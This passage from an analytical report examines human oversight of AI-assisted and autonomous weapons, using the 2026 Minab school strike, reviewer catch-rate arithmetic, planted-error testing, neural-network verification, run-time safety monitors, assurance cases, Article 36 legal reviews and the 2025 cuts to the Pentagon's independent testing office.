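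Telling operators to be sceptical of automation would prevent some errors and cause others. The Patriot crew trusted their system too much, but more trust would have helped aboard the Vincennes. Operators need to know when their particular system is likely to be wrong, which is much harder to teach than general scepticism.

People also make these mistakes without any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. The agreement among these sources raised Ramos's confidence but didn't make the reports correct. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos believes that AI that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, but still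 wants a person to make the decision.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to a reconstruction by AP (2026).

The strike is important evidence about human review, but there is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon carried it out. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials have described it as a decision-support program that identifies priority targets and helps choose weapons. The weapons that hit the school were reportedly Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to a target people have assigned.

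The school stood inside the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had been part of that base until it was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* concludes that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the compound. An American official told AP anonymously that an analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the people developing targets didn't know. Investigators found that the military's intelligence systems didn't communicate with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

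In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and rejected the possibility that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the base next door. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report: Reasonable Grounds to Believe US Committed War Crimes in Iran*). This is a formal finding, but its standard of proof is lower than that for a criminal conviction. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had done it. According to Egypt Independent, the Pentagon's own inquiry produced a first version of its report in April, and Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, has held it since. The report was still unpublished in late October.

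AI's role in the strike remains disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was probably to blame. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were blaming over-reliance on AI, along with old satellite images and staff cuts, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired General Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but his opinion does not establish what that person checked.

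These accounts can all be true. Software could have recommended the site because a record still listed it as military, and a person could have approved it after consulting the same record. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Comparing old and new satellite images would have helped, because the new ones showed extra walls and a separate entrance. A former Pentagon official told AP that the military's list of protected sites was also known to be out of date, and that cuts to the office responsible had stopped work on updating it.

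Reviewers may also have been short of time. According to The Decoder, AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war an American unit using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift on 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would get 24 hours. Nobody has published how long anyone spent on the school, and staff may have reviewed it long before the war, so this calculation shows only how much the time for checking can shrink with fewer people.

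Accuracy figures for Maven are of little help here. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's rate fell below 30%. The data are old, and they measure how well the software recognises things in images, which may not reveal a change of use, such as a barracks that has become a school but looks the same.

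### What a reviewer can remove from a list

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The value of this approval depends on how many wrong targets the reviewer catches and how many valid ones they mistakenly reject.

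Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors misses two, and one who catches 30% misses 14.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets left | Valid targets refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors, refuses 5% of valid targets | 18 | 2 | 49 |
| Catches 30% of errors, refuses 1% of valid targets | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Refuses 30% of all targets at random | 6 | 14 | 294 |
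| Catches 90% of errors, except for 12 caused by data that the reviewer shares | 7 | 13 | 49 |

The share of errors an overseer catches is informative only alongside the share of all targets they refuse. An overseer who refused 30% of targets at random would catch about 30% of the errors, and one who refused every target would catch them all.

Even the best reviewer in the table is wrong in 49 of 67 refusals, so about three in every four objections would lose commanders a valid target. Commanders might reasonably accept losing those targets to avoid 18 wrongful attacks. But they would see the lost targets straight away, and might never learn that the other refusals had prevented wrongful attacks. The reviewer could easily come under pressure to object less.

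The last row shows the Minab problem. If 12 of the 20 errors come from an outdated database that the reviewer also relies on, 90% accuracy on the other eight still leaves about 13 wrong targets. Adding an equally accurate, independent second reviewer would normally cut the remaining errors from two to 0.2 on average, but with the shared database it would only cut them from 12.8 to about 12.1. A recent satellite image would help far more than a second reviewer because it could reveal the database errors.

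The machine's error rate matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If better software proposed only two wrong targets per 1,000, even a reviewer who caught 30% of them would miss 1.4 on average, fewer than the two the best reviewer would miss with the worse software. Accurate machines tend to make their supervisors complacent, but an army would usually be worse off if it chose a less accurate machine to keep its staff alert.

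### How to test an overseer

An army can measure a catch rate by planting known errors in realistic trials. For the hypothetical munition, testers could have ordinary crews fly real or simulated missions and set the software to occasionally label a bus as a tank. The crews must not know when or how often this will happen, and an error counts as caught only if the abort order arrives in time.

Suppose crews catch 27 of 30 planted errors, or 90%. With 95% confidence, this shows only that their true catch rate is above about 76%. The calculation is the same kind used earlier to set limits on a weapon's failure rate. At 76%, a reviewer would miss almost five of the 20 wrong targets in the earlier example, rather than two. To show a catch rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, testers would need crews to catch all of 29 planted errors. If they planned to allow three misses, they would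 need 76 planted errors.

Errors are rare in real use, which makes realistic trials slow. If 2% of cases contain an error, crews have to work through 1,500 cases to encounter 30 errors. Raising the share to 20% cuts that to 150 cases, but people who have learned to expect an error in one case out of five will probably look harder than they would in a war. Testers could run most trials at the higher rate and enough at the realistic rate to measure how much performance drops when errors are rare.

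Tests also have to vary reaction time and workload. Testers might give crews either 30 seconds or 10 to react, with either one munition or four to watch, and plant 30 errors in each of the four combinations. If crews caught 27, 26, 25 and 15 of them, reporting only the average of about 78% would hide that crews with four munitions and 10 seconds caught only half the errors. Those conditions may be normal in a large attack.

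The planted errors must also include some that the crew's own information would hide. If every error is visible on the display, such as a bus wrongly selected as a target, crews may score well and still approve an attack on a school that their map lists as a barracks. In some trials, testers should leave the mistake in the database and put the evidence against it elsewhere, such as in a recent photograph that the crew would have to request. A low score in these trials would show that the review procedure needs changing, even if the crew was careful.

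Testers should also record how often crews stop valid attacks. Ten mistaken aborts in 200 valid attacks is a rate of 5%, and supports a claim that the true rate is below about 8%. Testers should then run the same missions with nobody supervising, and again with people choosing the targets unaided. Otherwise an army won't know whether the crew and the machine do better together than either would alone.

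These trials would still somewhat overstate how well crews would perform in combat, because crews who know they are being tested expect tricks, and they are not under fire. Planting errors in routine training over several months would make crews less likely to expect them.

### What the proposed remedies would change

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that this understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. It cites a laboratory study of how long it takes drivers to understand a traffic scene, and a Canadian military report on decision aids for telling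 friend from foe. A driver looking at a familiar kind of road may well need less time than an operator who has to work out whether a vehicle is an ambulance.

ARI presents five seconds as a bare minimum, and says that operators would also need training, good displays and a supportive culture. But in its account of the Patriot shootdowns, ARI argues that manual control means little when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, because the operator can't process and override a recommendation in that time. This undermines the five-second minimum. Patriot is also a defensive system that often has to react in seconds, so the exemption might well have covered the shootdowns that ARI uses to justify the rule.

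The rule would do very little for the hypothetical munition, because its operator needs 12 seconds and sometimes has only six, which would still comply. If the munition needs approval to attack, a slow operator misses a target when time runs out, but if it attacks unless the operator stops it, the delay may kill a busload of people. A fixed minimum would at least stop designers from building weapons that allow only two seconds. For supervision to be effective, the window would have to be based on operators' measured reaction times with that weapon, including the slow ones.

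Training has somewhat better evidence behind it, mainly the cadets' lower rate of following bad advice. The training was not randomly assigned, so part of the difference may come from the kind of people who attend West Point. In the nine-country study, people with a modest background in AI deferred to it more than people with almost none, so a short introductory course could conceivably make operators worse. An army could test this cheaply by randomly assigning crews to different courses and running trials with planted errors before the course and six months after it. The content of the training matters too, since the crew in the Tornado inquiry had learned in training to trust the software.

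Changes to the interface look promising, but the military evidence is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs make people check the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust. One design asks for the operator's own classification before showing the machine's. Both aircraft experiments did this, but neither compared it with showing the advice first, so they don't measure how much it helps. Asking first would also take time that the operator of a fast weapon may not have. A simpler change, a warning that the order to make the launchers ready would also fire them, might have prevented the second Patriot shootdown.

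Central Command responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A program that compared new satellite images with old ones could have detected the school's separate entrance, and its accuracy would not decline after 500 sites as a bored human reviewer's might. But if the program relied on the same outdated database, it would have confirmed the mistake, and could even make matters worse if reviewers took its result as independent evidence.

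Simple arithmetic about overlapping alerts supports limiting the number of weapons per operator. Neither of the aircraft experiments varied the number of things a person had to watch, though, so they provide no basis for choosing two weapons rather than four. A single limit for all weapons would be arbitrary, because the right number will differ between a munition that sends an alert every two minutes and one that sends an alert every hour. An army could set a limit for each weapon by adding munitions in trials until the catch rate fell below what its safety claim requires. Keeping to the limit in a war would take many operators. With 100 munitions in the air, an army would need 25 operators if each watched four, and 100 if each watched one.

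## Can proofs, monitors and assurance cases join the two approaches?

Engineers can build some limits into the munition that hold even when its classifier is wrong and its operator is slow. They can prove that its software obeys a rule, or fit a simpler device that takes over when the munition is about to break the rule. Both methods depend on assumptions, which engineers can track in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions.

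### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property. Unlike a test, which samples what the system does, a proof covers every case the mathematical model allows. The Department of Defense describes two main methods. In model checking, engineers build a finite model of the system and a program checks whether the model satisfies the property. In theorem proving, engineers construct the proof with interactive software, which lets them handle more complex systems.

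The requirement "never hit anything outside the search area" is a good candidate for a proof. Suppose the munition's software blocks a dive unless it estimates that the target is at least 200 metres inside the boundary. Engineers assume that this estimate is wrong by at most 35 metres, that the munition lands within 10 metres of the target, and that a target can drive at most 150 metres during the dive. These distances add up to 195 metres, so if the assumptions hold, the munition can't hit anything outside the area. Test flights could not establish this, however many were flown. The 200-metre margin prevents attacks in about 8% of the ten-kilometre square.

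The proof is about a model, so engineers also have to show that the real munition behaves like the model. If an enemy's false navigation signal shifts the munition's estimated position by 500 metres, the proof is still correct, but the munition can hit a village outside the boundary. A proof therefore depends on conditions, as a design standard does, but its conditions concern navigation errors and vehicle speeds, which testers can measure much more easily than an operator's attention.

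Engineers can't prove "never attack a civilian" in this way, because nobody can write the property in terms of the munition's inputs, which are mostly pixel values. Whether a person is a civilian may depend on what they were doing before they came into view. Engineers could prove that the munition never dives on an object that its classifier has labelled "bus", but the proof would still hold if the classifier labelled every bus "tank".

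### How far proofs about neural networks reach

Researchers therefore try to prove narrower claims about classifiers, such as that small changes to a picture don't change its label. A verification tool might start with a picture of a bus and allow every pixel to change by up to one brightness step out of 255. It then calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. If the score for "bus" stays above every other score, none of the allowed changes can make the network label the picture "tank".

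The calculated ranges are often too wide. If a network subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself, the answer is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the original range in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. The best tools also track some relationships between numbers, but they still have to split hard problems, and 30 rounds of splitting can produce more than a billion pieces.

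The field holds an annual contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the next year's contest had 30. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), but it accounted for only 18 problems, and some of those allowed changes to just one pixel.

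Most of the problems were far easier than anything a munition's camera would face. The researchers who supplied vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition network, for the contest had cut them down to two or three layers. These networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The object-detection problems used pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. In another set, the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a munition flying at 40 metres a second and taking ten pictures a second moves four metres between pictures.

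Allowing larger changes makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to withstand such changes. When each pixel could change by two brightness steps, one network labelled 85% of small photographs correctly, and the tool could prove that the label was correct and stable for 60%. On 14% of the photographs, the tool reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer. With eight brightness steps, a network of the same design labelled 58% correctly, and the tool could prove that the label was correct and stable for 35%.

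Verification tools can prove more when a network is small and has few inputs. One set of problems involves checking whether controllers with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters remain safe from every possible starting state. Engineers might be able to prove something similar about the software that steers the munition. For the munition's vehicle classifier, a realistic proof would cover slight changes to one picture of a bus, but not the same bus in fog or with stripes painted on it. Such a proof would offer some protection against sensor noise and slight tampering, but engineers would still need test images.

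Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. The runner-up gave none, although its developers built it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check.

### A simple monitor for complex software

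With run-time assurance, engineers leave the complex software unproved and add a simpler, separately checked monitor that can override it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the classic design, in which a monitor switches between a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee and a simple, safe controller.

1. The complex software issues a command, such as turning north to follow a vehicle.
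2. The monitor predicts where the munition would go and whether it could still turn back before the boundary.
3. If it could, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the command and gives control to the safe controller, which turns the munition away and climbs.
5. Once the munition is well inside the area again, the monitor returns control or ends the mission.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't need to do the other controller's job. It doesn't need to find tanks, for example, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify.

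The monitor has to act early enough for the munition to turn before it reaches the boundary. An aircraft's turning radius is its speed squared, divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and the tangent of its bank angle. For a munition flying at 40 metres a second and banking at 45 degrees, that is about 163 metres. If the monitor takes a second to react, the munition needs about 200 metres to avoid crossing the boundary, or about 330 metres if a wind of 15 metres a second is blowing towards it. A monitor set to act 250 metres from the boundary would pass every test on a calm day but fail in that wind.

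The best evidence for run-time assurance comes from the F-16 fighter. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls it up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, which is probably more recent, gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. Each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, but the figures come from years of real flying. The system also reverses the usual oversight assumption, because the machine supervises the human and still works when the pilot is unconscious.

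A newer system mixes commands instead of switching abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how they tested it on the X-62, a modified F-16. The computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It then calculates:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

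Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the backup manoeuvre, and β determines how sharply the computer intervenes. The backup command makes up 5% of the total when βh is 3, half when βh is 0.7, and all of it when h reaches zero, at which point the pilot's input has no effect.

In September 2024, test pilots flew 14 test points over five flights, and sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700, and the system prevented both. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 points, but by the zero-failure formula, that result only puts the failure rate below about 19%. Their proof also treats the aircraft as a single point in still air. The g-force can't exceed its limit in that model, but it did in the real aircraft, by fractions of a g, because the aircraft responded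 to commands with a slight delay.

Monitors also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the munition's complex software alone would take it out of the search area in fewer than one flight in 1,000, and the monitor stops more than 99% of those departures. The munition would then leave the area in fewer than one flight in 100,000. Demonstrating that directly would take about 300,000 flights without a failure. Testing the two parts separately would take 2,995 flights and 299 trials in which testers make the software misbehave on purpose. Engineers deliberately introduced faults into the space-debris gripper described by Farrell and colleagues, and its run-time monitors detected them.

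This calculation is valid only if the introduced faults resemble real ones. If the software and the monitor both rely on satellite navigation, one false signal could make both fail.

### Weapons without a safe fallback

A monitor needs a limit it can measure and something safe for the weapon to do on reaching that limit. While the munition is circling, the monitor can measure position, height and time, and the munition can climb away and later crash in an empty field that the commander has chosen. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar fallback for a mine-inspection drone, which retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. Once the munition has begun its dive, it can pull out only in the first few seconds.

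A ship's Phalanx gun often has no safe fallback. If a monitor stops the gun because an approaching object might be an airliner, but it is actually a missile, the missile may hit the ship. If the monitor lets the gun fire and the object is an airliner, the passengers may die. A monitor could still stop the gun from firing toward a friendly ship, because that check depends only on where the gun is pointing.

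Monitors are also little help in identifying objects. To check whether a vehicle is a bus, the monitor would need its own classifier, which would probably make some of the same mistakes as the main one.

An enemy can exploit a fallback too. If the munition abandons its attack whenever the data link fails, a cheap jammer is a good defence against it. An army that kept losing munitions this way would be tempted to disable the fallback.

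### An abort command that arrives late

A monitor enforces only the limits that engineers have thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps them find other limits, and is the hazard analysis that found 50 overlooked safety issues in an uncrewed aircraft. It treats the operator as part of the system.

For the munition, the analysts would start with a loss they want to prevent, such as the death of bystanders, and a hazard that could cause it, such as a dive at the wrong vehicle. Their diagram would show the operator sending orders through a ground station and the munition sending back pictures and alerts. An abort order would be unsafe if the operator sent it too late for the munition to pull out of its dive. It would also be unsafe if it left the munition just enough time to swerve into a neighboring house.

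The analysts then work out how each unsafe command could happen. They might find that the video reaches the operator two seconds late and that the munition needs another two seconds to pull out of a dive. They might also find that the display shows "abort sent" when the operator presses the button, even if the munition never receives the order.

The earlier minimum recognition distance of 540 metres left out these four seconds. Including them raises the minimum to 700 metres. Testing each part separately might not reveal the error, because the camera, link and button all work as their designers intended. Engineers can now correct the minimum distance and make the display wait for the munition's confirmation, and testers can time the whole sequence.

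### An assurance case for the munition

To build an assurance case, engineers start with a broad claim and break it into parts until evidence can support each one. They explain why the evidence supports the claim, and record possible "defeaters", which are facts that would undermine it.

Suppose the army claims that fewer than one flight in 1,000 over open country in clear weather ends in an attack on the wrong vehicle. It argues that the munition selects a wrong vehicle in fewer than one flight in 100, and that the operator stops at least nine in ten of those attacks.

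| Part of the argument | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition selects a wrong vehicle in fewer than one flight in 100 | 299 test flights near civilian vehicles, with no wrong selections | Wartime traffic resembles the test traffic | Three wrong selections in the first 50 combat flights |
| The operator stops at least nine in ten wrong attacks | Crews stop all 29 planted errors in time | Real errors are as easy to see as planted ones, jamming is no worse than in the trials, and each operator watches one munition | Crews miss errors in later drills, or the army gives each operator a second munition |
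| The munition attacks only inside the chosen area | A proof of the 200-metre rule, and trials in which the monitor turns the munition back | Wind and navigation errors stay within stated limits | The munition crosses the boundary, or an enemy falsifies its position |
| The army uses the version that the testers tested | A software check before each launch | The check includes the classifier | A unit retrains the classifier in the field |

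The case shows how much the safety claim depends on the operator. If nobody is watching, the same evidence supports a limit of only one flight in 100. A design standard that only required an abort button would not reveal this tenfold difference.

The army can also check the oversight assumption while the munition is in service. Suppose that in 30 of the first 200 logged alerts, jamming delayed the video so much that the operator had less than 12 seconds to respond. If wrong selections are as likely as correct ones to be affected, operators will be too late to stop about 15% of wrong attacks, so the assumption that they stop nine in ten is false. The army can learn this from the logs before anyone is killed.

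Engineers could then make the monitor enforce the assumption by blocking every dive until the ground station confirms that the alert has been on the screen for 12 seconds. The monitor still can't detect whether the operator is paying attention, so the army would have to keep planting errors in training.

Three wrong selections in 50 flights would also be a strong warning. If the munition's true error rate were one flight in 100, three or more errors would occur in only about 1.4% of 50-flight tests.

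### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

The people who write an assurance case usually want to show that the system is safe, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. Listing defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, helps somewhat, but a manufacturer can list only those it finds easy to answer. It would be better to pay a separate team to attack the case.

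An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. Many of the people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. Richard and colleagues warn of a similar problem with military AI agents, where claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them create only "the appearance of assurance". Attaching each assumption to a log, and to a threshold at which the army stops using the weapon, makes neglect harder to hide, but only if someone reads the logs.

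The Department of Defense acknowledges that assurance cases take a lot of time and resources, and that the overall confidence they justify is hard to assess. If testers have 95% confidence in the munition's error rate and 95% in the operators' catch rate, they can have at least 90% confidence in both together. To raise that to 95%, they would need 368 clean flights instead of 299, and 36 planted errors instead of 29. But no formula gives the probability that planted errors resemble real ones. A single percentage for the whole case would hide that assumption, so it is better to report the test results and the untested assumptions separately.

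There is very little direct evidence on whether assurance cases reduce accidents. The Department of Defense lists early detection of problems among their benefits, but gives no measurements. Comparing accident rates would be difficult, because serious accidents are rare and organisations that write careful assurance cases are probably careful in other ways too. A controlled experiment would be more practical. Researchers could plant known faults in a weapon's design, give some reviewers an assurance case and others only the test reports, and count how many faults each group finds.

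## Who reviews the evidence, and does the review happen?

A test report can protect people only if someone with the authority to reject the weapon reads it. In the United States, military lawyers assess whether there is any lawful way to use the weapon, senior officials check some autonomous weapons against Directive 3000.09, and an independent office oversees the operational tests of the largest programmes. Of these three reviews, international law requires only the legal one.

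### What the lawyers ask

A weapons review is a legal examination of whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires more than 170 states to conduct one whenever they develop, buy or adopt a new weapon. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The Harpy comes from Israel and the Kargu-2 from Türkiye, and neither country has joined the protocol. The United States has not joined either, but *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) reports that it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974 and now does so under Directive 5000.01.

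The lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering by design, and whether its users can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. A rifle passes easily because a soldier can aim it. Whether the soldier aims at the right person is left to training and, if necessary, a court martial.

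An autonomous weapon's software already contains part of the later decision to attack when lawyers review the weapon. They therefore have to ask whether a force using the weapon as intended could obey the rules on attacks. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

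A state has to judge the weapon's normal or expected use but doesn't have to foresee every misuse. This makes the operating envelope a legal matter as well as a technical one. The hypothetical munition might pass legal review for use over open country but fail for use over a town, so an approval that doesn't specify the envelope helps a commander very little.

Article 36 doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews, and very few do. Britain has published a description of its procedure but keeps the reviews confidential. Russia and China are parties to the protocol and don't publish theirs either. An outsider usually can't tell whether the lawyers saw any trial results, or how many trials those results covered.

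### What test data can tell them

Testers can partly measure distinction by counting how often the munition selects a bus, a tractor or an ambulance. The lawyers should see a separate figure for each, because a good average can hide a bad result for ambulances. They also need to know how the munition behaves at the limits of its operating conditions, what it does when the link fails, and how many of its mistakes real operators stop in time.

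The law sets no permitted error rate, so even with complete figures the lawyers have to decide whether a munition that attacks a wrong vehicle once in 1,000 flights is good enough. There is no reliable count of how often human crews make the same mistake. Some protected people are also hard to recognise. A tank crew that is surrendering may look much like one that has climbed out to make repairs. Testers could stage 59 surrenders and count how many times the munition does not attack, but soldiers in a war will surrender in ways the testers did not think of.

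Proportionality can hardly be measured. Suppose the munition finds a tank beside a house with four people inside. Testers can measure how far the fragments fly and might estimate that each person has a 25% chance of dying, so the attack would kill one person on average. But they can't measure the military advantage of destroying the tank, which may be about to break through the front line or may have run out of fuel 40 kilometres behind it. The camera image and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but the attack might be lawful in the first case and not in the second.

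Testers also have no agreed correct answer to compare the munition's choice against. If they showed the scene to 50 experienced commanders, and 30 would attack and 20 would not, the testers still couldn't score the choice as right or wrong.

Armies can partly avoid the problem by having a person make the judgement beforehand and giving the machine a simple rule. For example, the munition must break off when it detects a person or another vehicle within 50 metres, and testers can check whether it does. But the rule is much cruder than the law. A single civilian car 45 metres away would stop an attack on a tank that was about to overrun a battalion, while people inside a house, where the sensors can't see them, would get no protection from the rule. The commander's judgement can also be half an hour out of date by the time the munition acts on it.

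### Reviewing during development

Legal reviewers, like testers, have difficulty with software that keeps changing. Wood and Hamilton point out that developers may finish the next version of a model before testing of the current one is complete. If developers retrain the munition's classifier every two weeks and 299 test flights take 30 days, they will have produced two newer versions by the time the first version's results are complete. A review that begins only when the weapon is ready for use also finds problems when they are most expensive to fix, because later versions may already contain the same defect.

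Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. A company could ask for their opinion at any point during development. A lawyer who sees an early design might notice, for example, that the system would keep no record of why it selected a target, and adding a log at that stage costs much less than adding one later. The advisers would also collect evidence that the legal review, the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and the testers could all use.

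This would probably save time on redesign, but 299 flights would still take just as long. Because the company decides when to ask, the firms with the most to hide could choose not to. An adviser who has worked beside the engineers for two years may also find it hard to reject their product, so the final decision should go to a lawyer who took no part in the design. Wood and Hamilton describe the idea as a concrete step that won't solve the whole problem.

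### Why Congress wanted independent testers

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to judge new weapons independently. Accounts differ on which failure mattered most. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, names the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, and the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat and led to soldiers' deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) names the Bradley armoured vehicle. The Army had no complete test programme for the Bradley until late in its development, and the vehicle then missed its requirements for weight, water crossing and troop capacity.

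In all these cases the people who ran the tests, or who depended on the results, wanted the weapon to succeed. The services carry out most tests, but the office approves the test plans of major programmes, checks that the services follow them, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law bars manufacturers from taking part in operational tests, and the services may usually buy only a small batch, often 10% of the total, before the report reaches Congress. The secretary can still go ahead with a weapon that did badly, as happened with the F-35 fighter, but Congress will know that it did badly.

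### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to stop any work that the law doesn't require and to reduce its staff. The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The office also lost most of its 100 to 200 contractors.

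Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, that these slowed the delivery of good weapons to the troops, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The Pentagon added that the change would return the office to its legal role and show more trust in the armed services, which have their own test organisations. Some of this has support outside the administration. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown, that its work was burdensome as well as valuable, and that some scaling back might make sense. But Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, thought that after cuts of this size it would "unquestionably fail" at its mission.

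A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more programmes each, sometimes in fields they didn't know. One gap was in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and so matters a great deal for any weapon that relies on a data link or satellite navigation. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

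The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in May 2025 and removed 90 of them after the order. The cuts don't explain every removal, because some programmes had been cancelled or merged, but the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. POGO, which counts differently, describes how the Army's new XM7 rifle lost operational test oversight, although the office's latest annual report had given it a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

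The staff told GAO that troops are now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The staff have an interest in a larger office, and they reported a higher risk, not a count of missed faults. But such a count would be hard to obtain, since the people who would have found the faults have left.

Coverage is thinnest for the weapons that the Pentagon buys fastest. Its middle tier of acquisition skips many of the usual steps and is meant to produce a weapon within five years. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Two years earlier the office had received $10.6 million to cover more of them. Its staff suspect that the services could choose the fast route partly to avoid certain tests, and GAO asked whether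 Congress needs to require oversight explicitly.

The other 95 or so efforts may be well tested by their own services, but they lack an outside reviewer who can tell Congress that a test was too easy. Autonomous weapons are especially likely to be among them because the law requires oversight only for programmes that exceed a cost threshold or that the secretary designates as major. A cheap loitering munition may meet neither condition, even if its software selects the targets.

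The public now also sees less of the office's work. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported the end of the office's public reports in August. POGO (2026) has archived the old annual reports and oversight lists because the Pentagon had made them much harder to find.

### Does testing cause the delays?

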